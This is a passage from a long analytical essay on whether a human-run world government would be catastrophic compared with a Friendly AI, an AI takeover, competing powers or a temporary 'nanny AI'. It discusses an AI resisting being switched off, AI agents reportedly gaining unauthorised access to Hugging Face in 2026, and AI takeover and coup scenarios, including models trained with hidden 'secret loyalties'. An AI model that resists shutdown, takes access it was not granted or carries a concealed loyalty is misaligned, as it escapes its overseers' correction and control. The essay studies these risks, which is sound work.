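Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement, acting through regulation and an agency to enforce it, could force these organisations to build AIs that protect everybody's interests. He also complained that the institute's guidelines used words such as "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous standards, so a company could define them to suit itself.

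Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, writing that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world on purpose and that the real danger is doing it by accident. He argued that a company that told its AI to maximise profit would not get an AI that served its shareholders, because a company with such a crude idea of goals would not understand minds well enough to make the AI want what it intended. People who fought over an AI's values were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide." Anyone who did know how to give an AI chosen values could also give it values that represented all humanity. Yudkowsky thought that fair methods for choosing the values were easy to find, but that making any method work was hard.

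He also listed six assumptions behind Hibbard's proposal and rejected them all. They included the ideas that AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals, that they will improve gradually and at about the same rate everywhere, and that a government inspector could tell from a design whether it was safe. He could not write rules that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the problem well enough to have written the rules themselves. But he conceded that he might regard the matter as ordinary politics if AIs turned out to be programs with large social effects and no capacity for rapid self-improvement.

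Much of the dispute therefore depends on how fast AIs improve and how hard it is to give them goals. Hibbard was right that rich organisations would own the most powerful systems. But as Yudkowsky argued, an owner can't make an AI value profit just by telling it to, since nobody writes a utility function into a modern language model. Regulation might still help prevent accidents, for instance by slowing down developers who don't know what they are doing, even if no inspector could certify an AI as safe.

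Yudkowsky's answer is weakest for a company that has solved the technical problem, because being able to give an AI everybody's values doesn't make a company want to. He found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean", but he offered no evidence. His own later account of power gives a reason to doubt it. Young revolutionaries can sincerely promise justice and then find that they enjoy ruling, and the same could happen to the builders of an AI.

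His argument about the values themselves was stronger. Like Muehlhauser and Bostrom after him, he warned against making present-day values permanent. He thought it would be no fairer for one civilisation to determine the course of the next billion years than for one person to do it. This counts against giving an AI the fixed values of any institution, including a democratic one.

### How rules can bind people who change

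Vargas's success shows how a constitution can fail, but rules sometimes hold against a leader who wants to break them. A few judges can't enforce the rules against a president who has an army. Elkins and colleagues argue that rules work by helping other people act together.

Suppose a president wants to stay in office after his term ends, and only the army's top general and the chief justice, acting together, can stop him. Each values stopping him at 10 points, giving in at 0, and resisting alone at −30, because a lone resister would go to prison. The general does better by resisting only if she thinks the chief justice is more than 75% likely to resist too. If the limits on the president are vague, she may doubt that the chief justice thinks the president has broken them. If everyone knows that the constitution allows only one term, she can be much more confident that the chief justice will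 resist. The president can work this out too, so he may decide to leave office when his term ends.

Mexico's constitution of 1917 limited presidents to one term. An amendment in 1927 allowed former presidents to run again after a gap, and one of them, Álvaro Obregón, won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office. Mexico restored the full ban in 1933, and no president had got around it by 2007, when Elkins and colleagues credited this to Mexicans' great respect for the constitution. Democracy alone can't explain it, since Mexico was widely considered undemocratic until 1994. Some of those presidents may well have come to like power more than they had expected, but they still left office.

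This is one country, and Elkins and colleagues say constitutions survive ambitious leaders more often by adapting than by being enforced. But the case is a counterexample to premise 3 as stated. An institution may easily lose a broad purpose such as justice and still keep a simple rule for more than 70 years, much longer than most politicians' careers. The rule can hold even if the president's values change or were never good, but only if he can't replace the general and the chief justice with his friends before his term ends.

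## Why a human-like singleton might be a catastrophe

If a president puts his friends in charge of the army and the supreme court, neighbouring countries might still stop him. A singleton has no neighbours, so if something goes wrong with its leadership, someone inside it has to fix the problem.

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". By this definition, the agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

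A singleton doesn't have to use these abilities, so a world authority that could tax every country but never did would still qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were near enough to challenge it.

Bostrom uses "agency" very broadly. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and an upload that has made itself superintelligent and taken over the world. Even a moral code might be enough, if it told people to favour those who follow it and enough people followed it. Suppose traders everywhere refuse to deal with slaveholders, or with anyone who deals with slaveholders. A merchant who doesn't care about slavery will have to join the boycott to stay in business. Nobody is in charge, but slavery becomes about as hard to practise as if a world government had banned it. A code would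 have to cover far more than slavery to make the whole world act as one agent. The same method would also work for a cruel code, such as one that required everybody to shun heretics.

Democracy fits the definition because a singleton must be able to prevent internal threats to the world order, not to whoever is in office. A world republic could replace its president every four years and remain the same singleton. Bostrom also warned against assuming that a singleton would have the usual faults of a large bureaucracy, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand its own powers.

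The weaknesses of a human-like singleton depend on how it is governed. If a dictator or a small committee rules, much depends on their characters and on who succeeds them when they die. In a singleton organised like a government, power belongs to offices, so it matters less who holds them. But a faction may fill enough offices to take control, or officials may lose sight of what their rules were for.

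An upload would not have to die or hand over power to anyone. It could also fill every important post with copies of itself, leaving no independent general or chief justice to refuse its orders. Its main weakness is that it can edit itself, and each edited version is a kind of successor. A world ruler might move from one kind of singleton to another, for instance if a president made himself dictator and then had his brain scanned.

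### The Sysop

Yudkowsky meant the superintelligence in his Sysop Scenario to be unlike any human ruler. He arrived at the idea partly by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are uploads living in independent communities called polises. Yudkowsky didn't see why the polises would stay at peace. If every new superintelligence founded its own polis, most might be good, but he argued that sooner or later one would attack everyone without strong enough defences. If every polis had perfect defences, nobody outside could stop a polis's rulers from torturing trillions of minds.

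The Sysop would run underneath all these communities, as a computer's operating system runs underneath its programs. People could do whatever they liked with their own property, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but it illustrated his view that power needn't be meddlesome.

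The Sysop would be neutral between people, but it could not be neutral about the rules. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether parents coerce a fifteen-year-old when they stop her from leaving home. Yudkowsky left such questions, and even the decision to become a Sysop, to the AI. If the AI found it unsafe for all humanity to depend on a single system, it should allow several independent civilisations instead. He also said that his case for letting an AI rapidly gain great power depended on the claim that power corrupts only humans.

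Nobody outside could correct the Sysop, but Yudkowsky proposed a partial substitute. While the AI was young, it would count its own improvements. If it normally made 1,000 a day and had made 50,000 without anybody checking them, it would stop improving itself and call its programmers. Later it would understand the programmers well enough to predict their corrections, and it should then act on any they would have made for good reasons.

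He thought that no human could replace another person with a prediction, because nobody knows anyone else well enough. A dictator who claims he already knows what his critics would say is probably wrong, and has an obvious motive for imagining weak ones. So a human-like singleton needs real critics who can tell it things it doesn't expect to hear.

### Drift and capture

The argument for catastrophe is that a human-like singleton may drift, that a tyrant may capture it, that nobody can escape or outcompete it, and that it may last indefinitely.

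Some drift seems very likely over a few centuries, since constitutions seldom last that long, but its direction is much less certain. A world government founded in 1800 would have had to change a great deal before most people today would want to live under it. Drift supports the conclusion only if it is usually for the worse, or if a few bad changes are enough to do lasting harm.

A tyrant captures a singleton when he gains control of its powers and uses them for his own ends. A singleton's ability to prevent internal threats gives some protection against this. It should stop a revolutionary who wants to overthrow the world government, but it is little help against the head of the government's security service, who can take over the singleton's powers because he already controls the means of stopping threats.

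A would-be conqueror of today's world would have to beat or win over nearly two hundred states. Under a singleton, he would need to win only one contest, and that contest would attract the people who most want power. But a world government might guard its top offices far more carefully than any present state does, because so much would be at stake. Nobody has evidence about which effect would be larger.

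### When there is nobody outside

"If a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad," Bostrom wrote. He listed several ways other states can limit the damage when one state fails, none of which would help under a bad singleton. Other states may overtake the failing one economically, invade it, or take in people who leave. Their inventions may spread to it, and reformers or revolutionaries inside it may use those other states as a model.

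The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst governments of the twentieth century in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. More than 100 million civilians died under these governments. Caplan argued that the rulers needed only a small fraction of the brutality to stay in power, and that the main function of the brutality was to turn ordinary people, with their own selfish concerns, into willing servants.

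If Caplan is right, most of the killing was an attempt to remake people, and a perfectly secure ruler could still want to do that and would have more time for it. This makes it less plausible that a singleton would relax because he had no rivals and no longer needed to frighten anybody.

Fortunately, these regimes didn't last. In a post for Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died and that the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or these were short-lived by accident.

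*What the Future Holds* argues that a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. A fanatical founder's successor may not be a fanatic, and freer and richer countries give him other ideas. Of Caplan's three examples, only Germany's regime had to be removed by invasion. The Soviet Union and China changed from within, but their leaders could see how other countries lived. We can't tell from these cases how much they would have changed without other countries to compare themselves with.

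Suppose, for illustration, that a world government starts out well, but that a tyrant has a 1% chance of capturing it at each change of leader. If nobody can ever win it back, the chance that a tyrant will have captured it after 50 successions is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

If a captured government has a 10% chance of recovering at each succession, the share under tyrants, p, rises until captures and recoveries balance. At each succession, tyrants capture 1% of the free governments, or 0.01(1 − p) of the total, while 0.10p recover. The two are equal when p = 0.01/0.11, or about 9%.

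| Number of successions | Share under tyrants with no recovery | With a 1% chance of recovery | With a 10% chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 9% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% | 9% |

Recovery hardly matters during the first ten successions, because few governments have fallen to tyrants by then, but over a long period it matters more than anything else. If other states are responsible for nine in ten recoveries, removing them reduces the chance of recovery from 10% to 1% and raises the long-run share under tyrants from 9% to 50%.

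The 9% is the share of many governments that would be under tyrants at one time, so it shouldn't reassure anyone who lives under just one. Over 500 successions, a single government with a 10% chance of recovery at each succession would probably fall to tyrants four or five times, and each tyranny would last ten successions on average.

The real chances would also change over time, since a tyrant would probably use his first years in power to make recovery harder. A singleton might be safer in another respect, because there would be no foreign powers to install a tyrant and no foreign wars to give him an excuse for taking power. If this halved the risk of capture to 0.5% and the chance of recovery were 1%, the world would spend a third of its time under tyranny in the long run instead of half.

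### How long it could last

In his chapter, and again for Econlib (2008), Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. If the danger were spread evenly, it would be about half a percent per century, though he expected it to depend on events. He worried most about movement towards world government and technology that solves the problem of succession.

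We can't read the 5% as the chance that a human-like singleton would become totalitarian, because it also takes into account the chance that no world government ever arises. Suppose a totalitarian world government would have to begin as an ordinary one. To use invented numbers again, if there is a 50% chance of a world government in the next thousand years, Caplan's figure implies a one-in-ten chance that it would turn into a lasting tyranny. If there is only a 10% chance of a world government, the chance that it would turn into one is one in two. Either result would be alarming, but neither would justify saying that a human-like singleton *would* be a catastrophe.

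*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower than Caplan does. It describes his estimate as one of "perpetual" totalitarianism, although he required it to last only a thousand years. It argues for a low estimate by dividing the danger into several unlikely steps, in which a regime would have to dominate the world and then entrench itself. This is a good reason to doubt that lasting world tyranny will happen. It is less relevant to the argument about a human-like singleton, which assumes that somebody already dominates the world, so only entrenchment remains.

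Several technologies could help with that. 80,000 Hours lists better surveillance, ways of engineering citizens' behaviour, and longer lives for rulers. Caplan added genetic testing, in a passage he reprinted in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*. Political views are partly heritable, so a regime could use genetic tests to exclude people instead of searching for sceptical thoughts. The tests would be a crude filter, but a ruling party might be willing to reject a thousand loyal candidates to keep out one reformer. Bostrom thought a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it prevent all internal challenges. But he also mentioned that cryptography could make strong central control more difficult.

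AI could do more than any of these. The physicist Jess Riedel, who wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, has a definition that connects singletons with permanence. As *What is lock-in?* reports it, if the single agency at the top of the world is an advanced AI whose values don't change over time, those values are locked in. If they govern all life that originates on Earth, the lock-in is global. (Value lock-in in general is a state in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can change it any more.)

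A human regime could arrange something like this by having machines enforce its values. Suppose a ruling party trains AI systems to enforce its constitution and puts them in charge of the police, the army and the courts. The machines never retire, so the party doesn't have to worry that reformers will succeed them. They don't refuse orders, as a general might. If one of them begins to interpret the constitution differently, the others can replace it with a stored copy. The machines could keep enforcing the founders' values after all the founders had died.

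Such a regime would still need to give its machines the values it intended, and nobody has a reliable way of doing this. If it failed, it would lock in other values. But once the machines were working, the singleton could keep its values unchanged more easily than an AI with rivals could. Most of the mathematical difficulties with keeping goals arise when an agent rewrites itself or builds a smarter successor. An AI that has to stay ahead of competitors can't avoid this for long, but a singleton has no competitors and could stay exactly as it is.

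Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that this could happen soon. It puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, starts within ten years at more than one in three. If that led to explosive growth in technology and industry, many new ways of making things permanent would arrive in quick succession, such as the first division of the stars among owners. The owners might trade or give away some, but the final division would depend heavily on the first. A reader asked whether values would be as durable if there were many immortal institutions that disagreed. The stars example suggests that some things could become permanent even without a singleton.

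*God Hates Singletons*, published in the magazine Palladium, is the most direct denial that a singleton could last. It argues that minds and governments hold together only while they face outside resistance. A large singleton would need specialised parts, such as armies, intelligence agencies and industries, and each would develop its own interests. Even if they all agreed on ultimate values, they would compete for resources, and without a common enemy they would have no strong reason to stop. Some would eventually fight, and war would destroy any value that didn't help them win. A superintelligent dictator would either lose track of the factions or absorb so much of their conflict into his own mind that he became incoherent too.

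This is plausible as a tendency. Palladium supports it partly with results such as Löb's theorem, but an agent that can't prove itself trustworthy doesn't have to break into warring parts. Factions can also compete for a ruler's favour for generations without threatening him.

Even if Palladium is right, the result may not be much better. A tyranny that collapsed after a thousand years would still have ruled about forty generations, and a war between factions with the most advanced weapons ever built might be worse. The article's account of factions also supports the argument's first step, because it predicts that any singleton will lose the values it began with.

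### Keeping good values and losing bad ones

Wedrifid and Palladium worry that a powerful mind or government will lose its values, whereas Riedel's definition describes one whose values never change. These are opposite dangers, so a remedy for one can make the other worse.

| Starting values | If the singleton keeps them | If they change |
|---|---|---|
| Good | People go on living under good values | Drift: people may lose what was good |
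| Bad | Lock-in: people can never get rid of them | People may get better values, or different bad ones |

Goal preservation helps only if the singleton starts with good values. If it doesn't, people's best hope is that its goals drift, which is what premise 2 warns against. Russians after Stalin and the Chinese after Mao were lucky that their new leaders didn't share all of the old ones' goals. If Stalin had found a way to preserve his values in government forever, he would have met premise 1's stability requirement.

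Technology that solves the problem of succession would also work equally well for good and bad rulers. Living for a thousand years would let a wise ruler spare her subjects many dangerous changes of leader, but it would let a cruel one deprive her subjects of their main chance of escape. The people who most want this technology may be those who least trust their successors to carry on their work.

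A real singleton would probably start somewhere between the two rows, with mostly decent values and a few serious faults that hardly anyone had noticed, like the ancient Greeks' acceptance of slavery. It would do best to protect its methods of finding mistakes, including free argument, and leave most of its other values open to change. Protecting those methods is still a kind of goal preservation, and a tyrant would attack them first.

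The way a singleton came into being would affect the values it started with. Bostrom warned that an attempt to create one by force could be costly and dangerous. It would also give the singleton the values of whoever won the war. A singleton that grew slowly out of treaties would start with a compromise between many countries' values, which nobody would love but which would be less likely to contain any one group's worst ideas. For people who expect lock-in, these starting values would matter more than anything the singleton did in its first few decades.

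### Can checks inside replace checks outside?

Defenders of a world government can reply that it could build its own checks. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies and regions inside it. People could leave a badly run region for a better one, and reformers in one place could point to success in another. Regions would then give each other most of the protections that states do now, without the need for invasions.

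This would work well against a bad regional government but much less well against a bad central one, since the regions are independent only because the central government lets them be. A tyrant who captured the top offices could close the borders between regions, replace their governors and ban the newspapers that compared them. Internal checks therefore have to work before a tyrant is secure, or depend on people he can't quickly replace. Mexico's one-term rule apparently met the second condition for decades.

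In the invented example, the risk of capture at each succession is 1%, so the internal checks would have to rescue a captured government about 9% of the time to keep the long-run share under tyrants down to 10%. If they succeeded only 1% of the time, the government would have to reduce the risk of capture to about one in 900. Preventing capture can therefore compensate for weak recovery, but if recovery were impossible, no fixed risk above zero would be low enough in the long run.

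A second reply is that a singleton could be limited to a few tasks, such as preventing wars and banning the most dangerous weapons. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent singleton that the people under it would hardly notice, because it only enforced certain background conditions. Yudkowsky's Sysop has a similar role. A human world government could try to copy them by leaving schools, religion and most taxes to the regions.

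But a singleton has to be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, and an organisation that can do this can do nearly anything else. A force strong enough to stop every country from building a rival army is also strong enough to collect taxes from every country. The singleton's power is therefore limited only for as long as the people in charge choose to limit it. Self-restraint would be enough for a Sysop as incorruptible as Yudkowsky hoped, but the evidence on how power affects people is a reason to doubt that human rulers would keep restraining themselves. A rule that limits them would work only if others were willing and strong enough to enforce it.

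A safer arrangement would be an inspectorate with no army, which could enter any laboratory but would rely on national governments to act on its reports. If the governments always acted together, they would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. Governments that sometimes refused to act would be a check on the inspectors, but someone might build a forbidden weapon while they argued.

Caplan warned on Econlib that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government. He argued that this could lead to totalitarianism, which would be a greater threat than the dangers the government was meant to prevent. He thinks moderation and inaction are underrated. A reader pointed out that asteroid watchers were asking for only a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes, computers and cameras. Caplan's warning is fair about dangers that only a world power could control, but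 many dangers can be controlled without one.

### Extinction, tyranny or a poorer future

Whether a human-like singleton would be a catastrophe also depends on how bad a catastrophe has to be. Bostrom's *Existential risks* measures a risk by its probability, its scope (how many people are in danger) and its intensity (how badly each of them would be affected). A singleton rules everyone, so if it went wrong, the scope would include every living person, but the intensity could be anything from mild inconvenience to death.

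Deliberate extermination is the least convincing of the possible outcomes. A human ruler needs people to rule, and usually wants some of them to admire him. An upload with machines to do all the work would need people less, but that alone wouldn't give it a reason to kill them. A singleton could more easily destroy humanity by mistake, for instance by ordering everyone to use a technology that turned out to be deadly. It could do this even if it wasn't tyrannical and its values hadn't drifted. In a divided world, some country would probably refuse to adopt the technology.

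Caplan had tyranny in mind. For tyranny to become an existential catastrophe, someone has to capture the singleton, or its values have to become cruel, and then recovery has to fail. Bostrom counts a disaster as existential if it permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential, even if everyone survives. 80,000 Hours cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who similarly includes an enforced dystopia from which humanity can never recover. A tyranny that ended after fifty years would not qualify, though it would still be a catastrophe for the people who lived under it.

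A merely poorer future is much easier to reach. A well-meaning world government might ban some branch of medicine because of an early accident and never lift the ban. If a single country did this, its rivals would soon have healthier citizens, and its own people would demand the same treatments. Under a singleton, people might die of a curable disease for centuries without knowing that a cure was possible. This could happen even if nobody was corrupt and the government kept its values perfectly. The loss could be enormous, and with no other country for comparison, it might be the hardest of the three to notice.

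## Whether human rule is worse than the alternatives

A world government run by people might ban a cure for centuries or become a tyranny, but these risks are a reason to reject it only if an alternative would be safer. The alternatives include an AI built to be Friendly, an AI that seizes power, a world of many competing powers, and a temporary guardian. For each, we need to ask whose values would govern, who could correct mistakes, and how bad the worst case would be.

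### Switching on a Friendly AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that an AI designed to be Friendly would be extraordinarily dangerous. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the argument. He imagines that the Singularity Institute has built a superintelligent AI and has a formal argument, checked by a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people, that the AI's utility function is Friendly. If the institute then switched the AI on and let it reshape the world, Karnofsky put the chance of a bad outcome, essentially the same as an unFriendly AI would bring about, at more than 90%.

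Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure, but he described several ways the plan could fail. The programmers might fail to write down the values they intended, or they might succeed and find that those values are catastrophic. The utility function might also be safe while the AI's model of the world has a flaw that appears only after the AI changes its surroundings. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where experts with decades of practice still make mistakes in security proofs or prove the wrong thing. His underlying point was that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and nobody would have tested this one before the world's fate depended on it.

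One reader replied that not trying would be even worse, because the world would then almost certainly get an unFriendly AI. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 1% if nobody tries and just under 10%, the most Karnofsky allows, if somebody does. Trying is then well worth it, provided a powerful AI is coming anyway. If people could postpone it, that would be a third option.

Other readers worried about near misses. An AI indifferent to people might kill them, but one that cares about them in the wrong way might keep them alive in a world worse than an empty one. A commenter thought the easiest way to build such an AI would be to attempt a Friendly one and "get the sign of something wrong", for example by typing a plus instead of a minus. If trying to build a Friendly AI adds a 1% chance of such a world, and extinction counts as zero, then trying is a mistake only if the terrible world is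 at least about nine times as bad as the good one is good. Some people would say endless torture is at least that bad.

Another reader asked who had ever proposed not testing the machine. Someone else expected people to design the first self-improving AI with help from earlier AIs that were better than people at finding proofs but couldn't improve themselves. Testing and help from earlier AIs would both supply some of the feedback that Karnofsky found missing, and language models already help to build their successors. But designers can't test how an AI would behave in control of the world without giving it that control.

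Karnofsky's objection also applies to a human-like singleton, since people outside it couldn't correct it either. Human government at least has a long record, so we know many of the ways it fails and have some idea how to prevent them. We have no such record for a machine that rules the world. Karnofsky preferred AIs that work as tools and leave people to decide what to do with the results, but then we rely on whoever uses them.

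### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

One of Karnofsky's readers asked what a human-friendly intelligence would be, and remarked that humans aren't an example. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, takes a similar view of people in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He compares an AI that takes over the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do so, and leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad. He calls the piece a rough research note and isn't very confident in its methods or conclusions.

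Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and that many people still profit from both. AI developers try to reward helpful, harmless and honest behaviour instead, and they can monitor an AI's actions, and even its thinking, much more closely than a society can monitor its members. He therefore expects a typical future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a typical person.

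But a person or AI that seizes power is unlikely to be typical. Davidson also thinks we know much less about the values of future AIs than about those of people, so the AIs that seize power might be very bad even if most AIs are good.

We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose we score the values of people and AIs so that the average person gets 0 and better values get higher scores. People's scores have a standard deviation of 1, while AIs' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If everyone who scores below −1 seizes power, about 16% of people and 25% of AIs will do so. The people who seize power will average −1.5, and the AIs that do will average −2.8.

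Davidson partly disagrees, and thinks that whether a mind seizes power depends more on its respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on its long-term goals. A kind mind without that respect might take over the world to improve it. So the comparison depends on how strongly bad values correlate with willingness to seize power. The table varies this correlation while keeping the shares of people and AIs that seize power the same.

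| How closely bad values go with seizing power | Average score of people who seize power | Average score of AIs that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly in both (correlation of 1) | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| Moderately in both (0.44) | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Closely in people (0.8), loosely in AIs (0.3) | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Not at all in either (0) | 0 | 1 |

Davidson's view resembles the third row. If an AI took over, he would conclude that its developers had failed to make it accept correction, but he would be only moderately more pessimistic about its other values. If a person took over, he expects it would be someone self-obsessed, with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Such a person might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He allows that a ruler who already has everything would have less reason to mistreat others, but Caplan's account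 of the twentieth century's worst regimes makes this less reassuring.

Davidson also gives great weight to the fact that an AI able to seize power would have to be extremely intelligent, and so would avoid some enormous mistakes. For example, it might handle threats from rivals better. This is a weak reason to prefer the AI because, as he points out, a human ruler could follow an AI's advice.

His estimate of AI character is the most doubtful part. He based it partly on the AIs of early 2025, which he found humble, cooperative and kind, but he expected developers to train later systems mostly on tasks that a computer can score, such as writing software. Such training rewards completing tasks, and an AI driven mainly to do that might fill the future with things of no value to people. Later events give this worry some support. In July 2026 a large number of AI agents gained unauthorised access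 to the open-source AI platform Hugging Face, as the law firm Baker Botts recounts in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The agents' behaviour shows that a helpful manner is poor evidence of respect for other people's property, though it doesn't show that they were cruel.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that he and others had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. He also complained that readers were treating "might be worse" as "will be worse in expectation". The distinction matters because the two takeovers may differ in their worst cases as well as their averages. A human ruler would probably want some people alive, so he is less likely than an AI to cause extinction, but he may be more likely to torture people. Someone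 who thinks lasting torture is far worse than extinction could fear the human more, even if the AI would do worse on average.

### How a few people could use AI to take power

A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and civil servants, who can stop him if enough of them refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle.

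First, institutions could replace their staff with AIs loyal only to the person at the top. A general and a chief justice might together stop a president from overstaying his term, but they could do little if the soldiers were machines that obeyed only him.

Secondly, somebody could give AIs secret loyalties that are hard to detect. An engineer might train a model to behave normally until a particular person gave it an order, and a ministry could then buy thousands of copies without knowing whom they would obey.

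Lastly, a few officials in an AI project or a government could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Those systems might be better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. According to the summary of *AI-enabled coups* on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to stage a coup this way, and they could do it even in an established democracy.

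In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson describes three routes to a coup. Plotters could turn an existing army against its government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. Soldiers who obey the constitution would help against the first route but might act too late against the last, because the leader could change the constitution before anyone had a clear reason to resist.

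Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced ones with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If one provider's AI had a secret loyalty, another provider's AI might resist it. Most of these measures are meant to restore a ruler's old dependence on many people's cooperation.

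A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* thought that preventing human coups was unlikely to lead to an AI takeover instead. Plotters would have to trust their AIs to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to control those AIs, so an attempted coup would give disloyal AIs an unusually good chance to take power for themselves. If so, most successful efforts to prevent coups would result in no takeover at all, and we can support them without deciding which kind of takeover is worse.

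### Many competing powers

Other states can limit the damage a bad government does, and a similar argument might apply to AIs. One commenter on Karnofsky's objection suggested that an almost-Friendly AI with very stable goals could be worse than several AIs with different goals, because competition might stop any one of them from becoming an evil singleton.

But having many powers also increases the number that could destroy everybody. Davidson mentions the "vulnerable world hypothesis", Bostrom's idea that people may one day invent something so destructive that civilisation couldn't survive it without far stronger controls than we have now. Suppose that ten powers each have a 0.1% chance every year of releasing a plague that nobody could survive. The chance that at least one does so within a century is about 63%, compared with about 10% for a single power with the same yearly chance.

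Worldwide tyranny requires every power to become a tyranny at once, whereas a single power could use a doomsday weapon. If each of ten powers independently has a 10% chance of being a tyranny at any given time, all ten will be tyrannies about one time in ten billion. The true chance would be much higher, because real powers conquer each other, copy each other's methods and may use the same AI supplier. Even so, this difference shows why people who mainly fear a doomsday weapon tend to want central control and people who mainly fear tyranny don't. A treaty that dealt only with the deadliest technologies might reduce the danger from weapons without greatly increasing the danger of tyranny, if its signatories kept their own armies and courts.

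People could also lose control of a divided world without anyone seizing it. The computer scientist David Duvenaud discusses this "gradual disempowerment" in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*. He worries that people could lose their economic and political influence bit by bit, and that even their property rights could erode.

A government that depends on its citizens' work, taxes and military service has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Once machines do nearly all the work and fight the wars, a general strike hardly affects it. Schools and hospitals can then get worse even if nobody hates the citizens. Each budget can move a little money from people to computers, and each decision can look sensible.

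Competition might make this worse. Rivalry tends to correct mistakes that weaken a country, such as a ban on a useful medicine. But if neglecting people lets a country grow faster, its rivals will be under pressure to neglect their people too. Duvenaud argues that the incentive to grow also shapes culture, and that aligning AI with humanity may become unpopular.

This outcome isn't certain. Citizens who could still vote might tax the machines and live well on the proceeds, and people already protect pensioners who no longer work. But pensioners have working relatives who vote and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work were needed, people would have to rely on rights they had already secured and on someone's willingness to enforce them.

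### A temporary guardian

Ben Goertzel's nanny AI is meant to give humanity some of a singleton's protection without a permanent ruler, while people work out what they want next. Its builders would not have to put all of human values into it, so they might have fewer chances to make the mistakes Karnofsky feared.

However, a guardian that can stop every other AI project can probably also stop people from switching it off. Omohundro's argument implies that it would have a reason to resist if its goal were simply to prevent disasters, because the world would be less protected without it. Its builders would need to make handing over power part of the goal and decide when the handover should happen. A fixed date might come before people were ready, but if the guardian could decide when they were ready, it might never hand over power.

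Even a guardian that left on time would be worthwhile only if people used the time well. Ten powers with the risks in the plague example have about a 39% chance of destroying the world in 50 years. Suppose a guardian prevents this for 50 years but has a 10% chance of refusing to leave. If the powers are just as dangerous afterwards, the guardian has only postponed the danger and added the risk that it won't leave. But it may have saved people if they spent the 50 years developing vaccines that work against any plague.

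The table sets the options beside a human-like singleton.

| Arrangement | Whose values would govern | Who could correct mistakes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like singleton | Those of its rulers or founders | People inside it, if the rulers let them | A cruel and lasting tyranny |
| AI built to be Friendly | Those its designers gave it, perhaps through a procedure such as CEV | The AI itself, and its designers if it lets them | A near miss that is worse than extinction |
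| AI that seizes power | Whatever values its training produced | Only the AI | Extinction, or a future without anything people value |
| Many powers | Those of many different groups | Rivals, reformers and people who leave | A war or weapon that kills everyone |
| Nanny AI | Those of its builders, for a time | People, once it hands over power | It never hands over power |

Human rule isn't clearly the worst of these options. Replacing a human ruler with an AI would help only if the AI's designers had good reason to trust it, and Karnofsky's objection suggests that a formal argument wouldn't be enough. Only in a world of many powers could others correct one power's failure. That is a strong reason to prefer such a world for as long as no weapon makes a single failure fatal.

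### What companies and governments have agreed

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord therefore covers today's AI systems, not only machines that far outperform people.

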